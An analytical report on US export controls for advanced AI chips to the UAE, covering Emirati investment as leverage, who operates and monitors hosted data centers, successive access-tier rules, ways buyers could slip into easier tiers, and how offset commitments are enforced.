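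A more ambitious argument is that the investments serve as collateral. Emirati owners can't move a data center in Texas out of the country. If the UAE let excluded Chinese companies use its chips, the US president could declare a national emergency and freeze Emirati assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most American sanctions. The United States froze Iranian assets in 1979 and Russian central bank reserves in 2022, so a host would have to take the possibility seriously. A freeze would also harm the host immediately, unlike a refusal to sell it more chips.

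But new data centers add little to this threat. By the embassy's count, the UAE already has more than $1 trillion in the United States, and the president could freeze that whether or not the UAE builds a mirror of its campus. Collateral for a loan also works because the contract defines default and what the lender may take, but the published terms of the UAE agreement define neither.

A freeze would hurt Americans too. MGX owns Aligned alongside BlackRock, and it holds shares in American AI companies that the US government wants to see succeed. Other foreign governments might respond by moving their money elsewhere. A president might accept these harms if the UAE handed a large cluster to the Chinese military, but seems much less likely to do so if G42 trained a model without proper safety tests. A freeze also wouldn't switch off the chips in Abu Dhabi.

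The converse argument is that these investments give the UAE influence in Washington. MGX has backed OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and it owns 15 percent of TikTok's new American company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, owns Judan, a financial company that bought a majority of Alpha Wave Global, another investor in OpenAI and Anthropic. A minority shareholder usually can't tell an AI developer what to train, but a developer that expects to need more money has a reason not to lobby against its investor's chip purchases. Similarly, a governor who wants a new smelter has a reason to stay on good terms with the company building it.

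BIS gave Emirati investment as one of its reasons for relaxing controls in the July 2026 rule, which is some evidence of this influence. The agency put military cooperation first, so the investment may not have been decisive. Just Security predicts that the rule will increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy and points to a more direct connection. Before the November 2025 licenses, Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a crypto venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The purchase gave the president's family a financial tie to Tahnoon, who chairs G42, though the order of events doesn't prove a bargain and a crypto stake isn't a mirror investment.

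The argument about influence is the stronger of the two. A president would have to do something drastic and expensive to use Emirati assets as collateral, while the UAE benefits from its influence whenever an American official decides that a minor breach isn't worth a quarrel. That influence has limits. The UAE was already a large investor in the United States when Lutnick reportedly held up the licenses in 2025, though he did so to get more investment.

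## Who runs and watches the hosted data center

The ability to stop a machine in Abu Dhabi depends on the hosting rules, which are the conditions on who operates, secures, monitors and inspects the site there. Emirati investment in American data centers does not provide it. Several companies and a government each run a part of the data center, though officials often talk as if it had a single operator. The holders listed in the table come mostly from Chavez, who compared four Gulf projects in October 2025. The other two columns are inferred from how data centers work.

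| Layer | Who holds it in the UAE | What the holder can see | What the holder can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | The Emirati state | Total electricity use | The whole site |
| Building | G42 | Who enters, and which halls draw power | Entry, cooling, power to a hall |
| Chips | American companies for about 80 percent of the planned supply, G42 for the rest | How many there are and where | Any use of them, by removing them |
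| Cloud software | Microsoft on its own systems, OpenAI and Oracle (as planned) at the new campus, Core42 on G42's | Which machines are busy, and for whom | Any job |
| Customer accounts | The cloud provider | Names, payments, hours rented | One customer's access |
| Model weights | The model's developer | Every use of the model on its own systems | Use of the model, until someone else has a copy |

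### Land, power and buildings

G42 funds and owns the Abu Dhabi campus, and its data center subsidiary, Khazna, probably designs and builds it. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that American companies would "operate the data centers". Chavez describes a narrower role, in which American companies run the AI systems inside facilities that the Emirati side owns and operates. The difference matters in a dispute, because whoever runs the building can end a training run without knowing anything about AI. They can stop the cooling, and a large cluster will overheat within minutes.

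For example, on 1 March 2026, during the Iranian attacks, "objects" hit an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center in the UAE and started a fire. Emergency services shut off the building's power and its backup generators while fighting the fire, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Units in Bahrain, UAE Face Connectivity Issues Says Report*. AWS later said that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a site in Bahrain. It described structural damage, lost power and water damage from the firefighting (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

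AWS controlled the software on these machines and could help customers move their work to other regions, but it couldn't keep the power on. Local firefighters shut off both the main power and the backup generators. They had a good reason, and there is no sign that AWS objected. However, the police could do the same for a worse reason, and an operator in Seattle would be no more able to stop them.

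Some of the damage was permanent. AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of data centers with separate power supplies, and it had three in the UAE. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported in September that AWS could not recover data held only in one of the three, and that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. Customers with copies elsewhere could restart from those. The Bahrain region had been disrupted a second time in late March, after drone activity nearby, and Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers there again in July, when a ceasefire collapsed.

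The strikes are good evidence that control of the software is of little use without the building. They are weaker evidence about how the UAE would behave as a host, since the attacker was its enemy and the Emirati authorities were trying to save the site. The strikes also exposed a security problem that access rules don't solve. Normally only screened staff can enter a data center, but during a fire firefighters have to get in, and later so do the people who clear the wreckage. The locks and cameras may have no power during this time.

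### The rule on American operators

The hosting rule that officials cite most often comes from a May 2025 social media post, in which Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that the United States would authorize advanced data centers "in the UAE or abroad" only if they "operate with US government-approved" data center operators and cloud providers. The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* lists Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and AWS as examples. All six are American, but the wording requires only approval. "Operate with" would also let an Emirati company run the building, and perhaps more, alongside an American partner.

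BIS didn't write this promise into its July 2026 rule. The Federal Register text doesn't require an American company to run the machines, even when G42 or Core42 receives the chips directly, and it sets no monitoring or inspection duties specific to AI data centers. The rule also approves every Emirati government agency, including the defense ministry and the armed forces. An Emirati ministry could therefore build a cluster with no American operator if it respected the remaining bans on certain end uses and end users.

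Export licenses had been the obvious way to impose such duties. Chavez reported in 2025 that licenses for the UAE would probably require activity logs, allow audits and American inspections, and exclude Chinese technology and personnel. According to Just Security, the July rule lets companies like G42 buy chips without the security conditions that Commerce had attached to earlier shipments. BIS keeps at least one export control officer in the UAE, which helps it check whether shipments reached their stated destinations, but under the preliminary plan it could have up to 500,000 chips a year to check.

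Requiring a license for every new order also gives officials a regular chance to re-examine a site, but G42 no longer has to apply for one. Such reviews could catch the "drift" that Chavez warns of, in which a data center grows by small steps beyond the arrangement that officials approved. An operator might start with 100,000 licensed chips, then add a few thousand more, then extra power and cooling, then another building. Each change looks minor, and nobody reviews the much larger cluster that results.

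### The Microsoft–G42 agreement

The most detailed publicly described hosting terms are in a contract between two companies, Microsoft and G42. In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board (Microsoft, 2024). G42 agreed to move its data platform and other important systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. G42 also removed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and sold its stakes in Chinese technology firms. Chavez counts these as voluntary steps, taken under political pressure, that went beyond what the contract required.

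The contract is called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, but no government is a party to it. Microsoft described it in November 2025 as a binding framework "between two private companies", drafted in consultation with both governments and with members of Congress. It covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and know-your-customer checks. Chavez adds that it provides for financial penalties and for arbitration in London, so Microsoft could pursue a claim without going to an Emirati court. The US government presumably couldn't bring a claim itself and would have to press Microsoft to do so.

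Microsoft's joint statement with G42, *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024), describes a compliance committee from both companies that meets every quarter and teams that review progress every week. As company policy, G42 and its affiliates refuse to do business with anyone on the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several American lists of restricted parties. The two governments provide "support and oversight", but the statement doesn't specify what the committee reports to them or how often.

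The same statement partly explains "responsible AI", a phrase the Emirati embassy doesn't define. G42 was adopting Microsoft policies that call for digital safety and cybersecurity plans when a company trains or deploys a model. They also call for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Like a safety condition, these policies cover how G42 develops its models. But the statement names no test a model must pass and no result that would stop a release, and it gives outsiders no say in either.

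It is less clear whether Microsoft can audit G42. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* says the deal gave Microsoft "audit rights" over how G42 used the technology. Microsoft's own accounts don't go that far. They mention a compliance system based on "industry best practices and auditing standards", which could describe checks that each company makes on itself. Microsoft may well have a right to audit, since a contract like this would normally include one. But the companies haven't published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft can inspect without notice, whether it must tell Washington about a breach, or whether it has ever claimed a penalty.

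The agreement also covers only part of G42's business. Chavez reads it as applying to the Azure systems that Microsoft operates inside G42's data centers, and found no equivalent for Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt first phase of the new campus that G42 is building for OpenAI. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE and licenses for 60,400 more. A GB300 does several times as much work as an A100, which dates from 2020, so the 60,400 represents far fewer actual chips. Also in November, Commerce cleared G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300s of its own.

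### How G42 monitors itself

For chips that Microsoft doesn't run, the main safeguard is the Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security controls that G42 applies to its own data centers. G42 says these include access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and separation of regulated equipment from other equipment. It says the controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the American standards agency's catalog of security measures for federal computer systems. Organizations choose measures from this catalog to suit their risks, so following its principles is a looser claim than passing an audit against a fixed list.

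The ambassador, Al Otaiba, introduced the system in May 2025 with a promise of regular audits, third-party validation and active oversight by both governments. In November, G42 (2025) said that the environment had been "approved" under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines, and in spring 2026 the State Department described the system as "already operational". But neither government has published an audit or named the third parties. The July rule also doesn't make G42's approval depend on keeping the system. G42 still has strong reasons to keep it, since its approval expires in April 2027 and its executives have discussed selling a majority stake to American companies.

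G42 wants to add a second system, which it calls a common operating picture, a military term for a single display that gives every commander the same view. G42 announced its version on 23 February 2026. The next day, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that it would let American policymakers confirm that nobody was improperly using clusters "used and owned by G42", according to Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*. Helberg called the system a pilot and said that G42 was taking part voluntarily.

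The system is supposed to verify where the chips are, who has physical control of them and whether each use is authorized. G42 also plans to track computing work by the token, the small piece of text that a language model reads or writes, and to protect the records with cryptography. Its announcement doesn't explain the method. One common approach adds to each log entry a code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone later alters a record, the codes no longer match. This wouldn't reveal work that the system never recorded, and G42 runs the machines that would do the recording.

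Even a log without any customer data could reveal a good deal about frontier development. Suppose it showed 35,000 GB300s working on one job for 30 days, with each chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, a plausible rate for training. The job would come to:

35,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about nine times the training compute at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. An American official could spot a run of this size and ask about it. The log wouldn't show what the model could do or whether anyone had tested it. G42 has also offered the system as a check on unauthorized users, not on training.

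It is hard to tell how much of this exists. In November 2025 G42 referred to a common operating picture that the two countries had already developed, though the company may have meant only a shared understanding. Three months later it announced its "intent to develop" one. After a meeting of officials in March, the State Department said G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the idea, according to Bloomberg Government. The UAE Embassy now says G42 is "piloting" it.

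The descriptions also disagree on who would see the results. Helberg spoke of policymakers, the embassy speaks of "US partners", which could mean companies, and G42 promises "structured engagement channels with relevant regulatory authorities". An official with a live view could follow up a suspicion the same day, but one who received periodic summaries would depend on what G42 chose to include. Helberg also described the system as covering clusters that G42 owns. American companies were due to receive four-fifths of the planned chips, and he did not describe Washington having a similar view of those.

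### What a cloud provider knows about its customers

A cloud provider knows who pays for an account and how many machines it uses. It usually doesn't know what the customer does with them, partly because customers want it that way. Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli defense ministry shows that an operator can cut off services but may not notice how they are being used. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that the ministry was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft opened a review and in late September disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by one of the ministry's units. "We do not access our customers' content in this type of investigation," Microsoft (2025) said.

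Microsoft, an American operator, has cut off part of a friendly government's military, which is real evidence that a cloud provider can act against a powerful customer. But journalists found the problem, and Microsoft took about seven weeks to act after they published. A frontier training run can finish in a few months. The reporters also had sources inside a closely watched conflict, and they probably wouldn't have similar sources for a private training run in Abu Dhabi.

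The host government may also be the customer. In March 2025 the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42 to run government services on a "sovereign cloud", which keeps data under local legal control. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, attended the signing. If Microsoft suspended G42 over a breach, it could be punishing its partner in a contract with the government that also owns the land where Microsoft's machines are housed.

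The UAE is offering foreign governments a similar arrangement. Under its "Digital Embassies" plan, another country could keep data and run programs in Emirati data centers, with both remaining "fully subject to" that country's "national laws and policies," according to Computer Weekly. Core42 would handle the technical side. This may suit a small state that can't afford its own data centers. But anyone who wanted to inspect the machines would have to deal with a third government, and Computer Weekly doesn't explain how American monitoring would fit with a promise of full sovereign control.

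### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without its developer. In May 2024, Smith told Reuters that a second phase of the G42 deal might involve exporting weights, but gave no timeline (The Japan Times, 2024). Some models' weights are probably in the UAE already, because a chip needs the weights in memory to run a model, and Microsoft said in 2025 that it was using its chips there to provide models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. These copies would be inside Microsoft's systems, which is different from giving G42 its own copy.

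Microsoft has considered protecting chips and weights with what it calls a "vault within a vault", a locked and separately controlled area inside a data center. Such protection matters more for weights than for computing time, because an operator that catches an excluded customer can end its use of the chips by closing the account, but neither closing the account nor cutting the power will recover copied weights. The building's owner is also better placed than a distant hacker to steal the weights, because physical access to a machine allows attacks that don't work over a network.

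G42 also develops models, including Jais, a large Arabic language model that it built with the American chipmaker Cerebras and an Emirati university. If G42 trained a future version on an American cloud provider's machines, the provider could interrupt the training. But once G42 had the finished weights, it could move them to any other cluster, and the provider could no longer control the model.

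### Could an operator stop its host?

The main argument for relying on American operators is speed. A company that runs the cloud software can suspend an account, stop its jobs and revoke its passwords within hours, from another continent and without a court order in Abu Dhabi. Washington can also give a lawful order to Microsoft or Oracle much more easily than to G42, because both are subject to American law. If the host seized the machines in response, it would have to install new software and do without the suppliers' support, and it could not expect to receive more chips.

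This would be a serious obstacle for many countries but less of one for the UAE. Core42 already runs a cloud business and installs its own clusters in the United States, so it has people who could probably get seized machines working again. The host can also pressure an operator long before it seizes anything. Microsoft has almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, who must obey Emirati law while there. The company also depends on Emirati electricity and, for some of its systems, on G42's buildings.

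Microsoft also has a lot of money at stake. It plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE by 2029, more than $7.9 billion of it after 2025. It owns part of G42, its president took a seat on G42's board, and it sells services to G42 and to the government of Abu Dhabi. A Microsoft compliance officer who found a breach would have to report a company that Microsoft partly owns. Microsoft might still act, because losing Washington's trust could hurt it more than losing the Emirati market. It would probably act on a flagrant breach, such as selling computing time to the Chinese military, but delay on a doubtful one.

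Chavez worries that the host's sovereignty over the physical site may eventually override American influence. Yu (2026), in *The AI Race Beyond Chips*, worries instead that a host can pay for a data center and end up as "merely a landlord" while foreign companies decide prices, customers and data rules. Yu argues that these matters are settled by financing and operating contracts, which are rarely public. Both concerns can be valid, since the operator decides who uses the chips day to day, possibly without the host's knowledge, but the host controls the police and the power supply if there is an open confrontation.

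Neither kind of control helps much when the operator is also the developer, although an American operator is a check on Emirati and third-country customers. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI is expected to supply models and help operate the systems they run on. If OpenAI trained a hazardous model there, the company best placed to notice would be the one doing the training. G42 could cut the power, but it would have little reason to do that to its most important tenant and might not know what the run was for.

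The Trump administration nevertheless wants to spread the arrangement. Its American AI Exports Program, set up by executive order in 2025, promotes packages that can combine American chips, cloud services and models for buyers abroad. These packages wouldn't necessarily put Americans in charge of each site. In Saudi Arabia, AWS is due to run the cloud in its joint project with Humain, while Humain will run its own Nvidia data centers. Helberg has suggested that G42's monitoring system could spread across Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains that the UAE joined in January 2026. The executive order assigned an interagency group to coordinate diplomacy and finance for the exports, but Chavez found that it made no agency responsible for monitoring the systems once they were running.

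## How access tiers sort countries, companies and orders

Access tiers determine who can get chips by sorting countries, companies or orders into classes with different rights, while hosting rules apply once the chips are installed. The United States tried three sorting methods in eighteen months. A January 2025 rule sorted buyers mainly by country, a draft from early 2026 sorted orders by size, and BIS's July 2026 rule for the UAE sorts recipients by name. China got its own tier in January 2026.

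### Country classes in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three classes. The Biden administration published it in its last week in office. The rule required a license to export the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed this requirement for some countries. Companies from eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy chips for use in those countries without a license if they certified that they would respect limits on resale and cloud access. BIS continued to apply a presumption of denial to Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, so it would normally refuse them a license. Every other country was in a middle class, which included the UAE and Saudi Arabia but also India,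 Israel and Poland.

BIS rationed the middle class by total processing performance (TPP). This multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Dividing the rule's limits by that figure gives a rough number of H100s for each way of buying chips:

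| Route for a buyer in the middle class | Limit in TPP | H100s | Main requirement |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Small order | 26.9 million a year per owner | 1,700 | A certificate that the owner is under the limit |
| Ordinary license | 790 million per country through 2027 | 50,000 | A firm purchase order |
| License after a government agreement | Up to 1.58 billion per country through 2027 | 100,000 | Security assurances from the buyer's government |
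| National validated end user | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027, per company in each country | 40,000 rising to 320,000 | A full security program and an agreement between governments |

Small orders and validated companies' chips didn't count towards the national limit, and several validated companies could each use a full allowance in the same country. BIS set each company's allowance to lag about a year behind the cluster size it expected a developer to need for the most advanced models. As a validated company, G42 could have held chips equivalent to about 270,000 H100s by late 2026. It had sought 100,000 newer chips a year, each equivalent to more than two H100s, so one year's supply would have used up most or all of the allowance.

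Large American cloud companies could apply for a single approval to build data centers almost anywhere. In return, they had to keep at least half of their advanced AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the allied group. A company that used its full 7 percent in the UAE would therefore have had at least seven times as much at home. This was a kind of mirror investment requirement, but it applied to the American company instead of the host country. Unlike the UAE's later promise, it had a published ratio and a twice-yearly report that BIS could use to check compliance.

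The security duties were also more exact than anything the two governments have published about Abu Dhabi. An accredited outside assessor had to certify each year that a validated company's data centers met the "FedRAMP High" standard, which the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. G42, by comparison, says it follows the principles of the catalog of security controls underlying that standard. Validated companies had to vet staff, reject significant Chinese ownership, remove Chinese advanced chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, and keep usage logs. They also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, though these would do little to stop the host country's police.

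The rule was never properly tested. BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce it, two days before companies had to start complying. Earlier that month, a BIS spokesperson had called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a "much simpler" replacement, according to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025). Saudi Arabia and the UAE had been lobbying hard for looser limits. On 15 May, the day of the compliance deadline, the United States and the UAE announced their own agreement in Abu Dhabi.

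BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, eighteen months later (박 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). The delay caused a problem with exports to Chinese companies abroad. Since 2023 BIS had required a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. The Diffusion Rule moved that requirement, for the most powerful chips, to a different part of the regulations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, some exporters may have assumed that the older requirement no longer applied either. BIS clarified on 31 May 2026 that it did. Exporters still needed a license to send these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or the UAE, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

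### Order sizes in the draft of early 2026

The simpler replacement took nine months to appear, and then only as a draft. On 5 March 2026, Alper and Nellis of Reuters described a document that sorted orders by the number of chips:

| Size of the installation | What the draft would have required |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possibly a license, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster |
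| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits from US export control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centers, or security guarantees |

3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives the unit as Nvidia's GB300. At 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, 1,000 GB300s would need roughly 3 megawatts, and 200,000 would need about 570 megawatts, a little over half of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi.

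Reports differ on the most important term, which is whether the top tier required investment. 3DTested read it as essentially doing so, while Reuters reported a choice between investment and security guarantees. If the buyer could choose, a rich ally might have offered guarantees instead of investing.

Either version would have been a large change. The Diffusion Rule had not required buyers to invest in America, and it had placed few restrictions on close allies. The new draft covered "virtually all exports" of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Commerce said it was discussing how to formalize the approach it had taken with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The mirror investment would then have become part of the general export terms, and Germany or Japan might have had to make it too. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration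 official, told Reuters that the rule could help stop diversion to China. But he thought it was too broad and suspected that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than it wanted security.

A government website listed the draft as pending review on 26 February, and Commerce withdrew it on 13 March. An official said only that it "was always a draft", and the withdrawal notice gave no further details, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A former official told Freifeld of Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to lead in AI while protecting national security. This is one unnamed person's guess, but it fits the circumstances. The administration had spent a year attacking Biden's rule as a burden on American exporters, yet its own draft would have required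 licenses for sales to allies that Biden had largely exempted.

### Named recipients in the UAE rule

Four months later, in July 2026, BIS put part of the Middle Eastern approach into a regulation for a single country, the UAE. BIS assigns countries to lettered groups, which help determine when an exporter can ship without an individual license. The rule moved the UAE out of D:3 and D:4, the groups for concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, and into A:5, the group that gets the most generous treatment.

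This move alone would have let almost everyone in the UAE get AI chips without a license. BIS was then enforcing its license requirement for the most powerful chips mainly in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and it exempted any country also in A:5. The Federal Register text therefore includes a separate provision that keeps the requirement for the UAE, and a list of exempt recipients.

Many news reports missed that provision and said that advanced chips no longer needed a license anywhere in the country. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* explains that the rule widens access to license exceptions, but BIS must approve the recipient. A start-up in Dubai still needs a license, and so does MGX. The reports were less wrong about the market, since the preliminary 2025 plan divided the UAE's chips between American companies and G42, and the list of approved recipients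 may well cover most of the chips that anyone intends to ship.

The three parts of the list, Supplement No. 8, carry different rights. Emirati government agencies can receive AI chips without a license and can also use Strategic Trade Authorization, an exception that covers certain military and dual-use goods. Their approval doesn't extend to state-owned corporations or government contractors. G42 and Core42 can receive the chips without a license but can't use the wider exception. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries can do both, so they can import things like thermal cameras to guard a data center.

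Other companies can ask to join the list. An American developer that isn't on it, such as Anthropic, would write to BIS, and the commerce secretary would have 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The supplement gives no role to the Departments of Defense and Energy, which usually help review export licenses. It also sets no limit on how many chips an approved company may receive. The secretary decides the "scope" of each approval, but the text describes this as a choice between chips, the wider exception or both, so the secretary probably couldn't use it to require, say, safety tests of models.

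Approved recipients still need licenses under part 744 of the export regulations for certain end uses and end users, even where the country's group would not require them. These include work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, certain foreign military and intelligence users, and companies on the Entity List, BIS's main blacklist. Being on an approved list does not legally allow G42 to pass its chips to a blacklisted Chinese company. But the July rule narrowed these duties slightly, because some restrictions on missile work apply only to countries in group D:4.

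BIS estimated that exporters would file about 50 fewer license applications a year under the rule, counting those for chips and all other items. That is a small reduction in paperwork, but a single application could cover tens of thousands of chips.

### Conditional sales to China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to export advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) allows case-by-case review for some older chips, those with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits.

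The exporter has to show that sales to China won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. For each product, the total TPP shipped to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received since the product's launch. This limit will stop growing once American buyers switch to newer chips. In March 2026, officials were also considering a limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026).

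The route is open only to chips exported from the United States, so Nvidia has to bring H200s there from Asian factories. The government then appears to collect a 25 percent tariff on them, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. President Trump had said in December 2025 that he would allow the sales in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. Like the UAE's mirror investment, the tariff is a payment for access, but it is far easier to verify because customs officers can collect it before the chips reach China.

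Before export, an independent American laboratory must also test a sample of the chips in every shipment. The laboratory confirms their processing power, memory and connection speeds, so that an exporter can't pass off a faster chip as an H200. BIS describes such laboratories as checking products against "quality, safety, and regulatory standards", but these tests don't cover the safety of AI models, and a chip that passes can still be used to train a dangerous one.

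Other conditions do concern use. A buyer must describe how it will screen cloud customers and keep out military users. The exporter must list any intended remote users headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. Unless BIS agrees, a cloud company may not share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not disclosed in the license application. In March 2026, Alper and Nellis reported that security requirements were holding up the shipments, which China might abandon as a result.

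Oddly, a Chinese company can now get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai but still faces a presumption of denial if it wants the same chips for a data center in Malaysia. It is also odd that, on paper, the January rule requires a Chinese cloud company to disclose more about its customers to get H200s than the July rule would require of G42 for much better chips, though BIS has reason to trust G42 more and G42 has voluntarily offered some monitoring.

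### What officials can see under each design

The Diffusion Rule would have given BIS the most information. Purchase orders would have shown how much each country was buying, and validated companies would have had to account for the chips in each building twice a year. They would also have had to keep usage records and give BIS compliance records on request. Officials might have been able to reconstruct a training run afterwards, but they couldn't have watched one as it happened.

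Under the March 2026 draft, officials would have visited some of the larger sites, while Nvidia or AMD would have monitored the smallest. The China rule requires more information about customers than about buildings, and the UAE rule requires the least information. BIS knows which companies it has approved and can consult ordinary export filings, but G42 may receive chips at any of its addresses in the UAE without reporting a new site. Large cloud companies approved under the Diffusion Rule would have had to give BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new data center. That notice would be useful now that the UAE is considering a network of smaller sites instead of one campus.

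### How a buyer gets into an easier tier

Order size is probably the easiest thing for a buyer to adjust. Reuters described thresholds for each installation but no method for adding installations together. If the UAE split its 5-gigawatt campus into ten equal sites, each would hold about 175,000 GB300s, and none would reach the tier where the draft called for investment. BIS might have closed this gap in a final rule, but it would then have had to decide which sites to count together, and a threshold of 1,000 chips would have given it many applications to check. India raised its threshold for defense offsets after a similar problem.

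The Diffusion Rule's national limits were harder to avoid because BIS would have added up all licensed chips in a country. The exception for small orders was easier to exploit. Ten companies with separate owners could each have bought 1,700 H100s a year, or 17,000 together, without using any of the national allowance. BIS tried to limit this by excluding sales through distributors and requiring notice of shipments above about 200 H100s' worth. The exception also didn't let buyers transfer the chips to one another, so someone building a cluster through paper companies would have had to break the rules, though BIS would still have had to detect the violation.

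Counting chips also leaves a loophole, because a limit of 200,000 chips allows more computing with each new generation. Measuring the limit in TPP avoids this, but a manufacturer can design a chip to fall just under a technical limit. Nvidia did so after the first controls of 2022, selling slower versions of its chips in China until BIS changed the limits the following year. The laboratory tests in the China rule guard against false specifications, but a chip that is truly just below the limit would pass.

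A buyer can't get around a list of approved companies by splitting its order, but it may be able to rent from a company on the list. The UAE rule requires approval for all end users, but export law normally treats an end user as someone who receives and uses the goods. A cloud customer receives no chips, so it may not need approval. A company can also change its nationality, which the July rule encourages G42 to do before its approval expires. American ownership also helps under a November 2026 rule that requires licenses for chips going to five more countries but excludes qualifying American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

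### Whether any tier asked for safety

The Diffusion Rule came closest to governing how companies develop frontier AI. A validated company needed permission to train a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) with 10²⁶ or more operations outside the United States and the eighteen allies. It also needed permission to rent out machines for such training to a company from outside those countries. The 30-day run on 35,000 GB300s described earlier would have used about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under this threshold, and would have crossed it on the thirty-fourth day if it had continued. The rule also required a license to send the weights of such a model to most foreign companies, with a presumption of denial for those outside the allied group.

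BIS justified the rule partly on safety grounds, arguing that a slower spread of models and large clusters would leave time to understand the risks of each generation and develop "safety mitigations". But the rule didn't require anyone to use that time. It specified no dangerous capability for developers to test and no result that would stop a release. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated models, was to help decide whether a closed model was less powerful than the best openly available one. If it was, the developer no longer needed a license to export the weights. This test used common benchmarks of general ability and served only to decide whether the weights were still worth protecting.

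The later tiers had even less to do with model safety. Reuters found nothing about model weights in the March 2026 draft. The China rule restricts who may receive weights, regardless of what the model can do. Under the UAE rule, the ban on weapons work in part 744 could apply if an exporter knew that a customer wanted chips for a biological weapons program. It probably wouldn't apply to a company training a general model that later proved useful for such a program.

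Even the Diffusion Rule made an exception for developers who publish their weights. OpenAI would have needed a license to give G42 a private copy of a model above the threshold, and BIS would probably have refused. But OpenAI could have put the same weights online for anyone to download, without testing them first, and not broken the rule.

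## How offset commitments have been enforced and evaded

Neither government has published a penalty for breaking the mirror investment promise. Most defense offset agreements include one. American companies reported signing 38 such agreements in 2015, and 36 included a penalty for non-performance, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Yet *Defence Offsets* (Magahy, Vilhena da Cunha and Pyman, 2010), a study for the anti-corruption group Transparency International, found that unfinished obligations appeared to be widespread and that buyers often renegotiated them instead of collecting damages.

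### What a buyer can do about a shortfall

Many agreements provide for liquidated damages, a sum fixed in the contract so that the buyer doesn't have to prove what it lost. The buyer still has to collect the money, and a seller can spend years disputing whether it fell short. With a performance bond, a bank promises in advance to pay if the seller fails, and once the buyer has called in the bond, the seller has to argue to get the money back. Other agreements add fees or enlarge the obligation when a seller misses a target. Buyers can also use the main contract as security. Irwin and colleagues warn arms makers that the last installment sometimes depends on the outcome of the offset.

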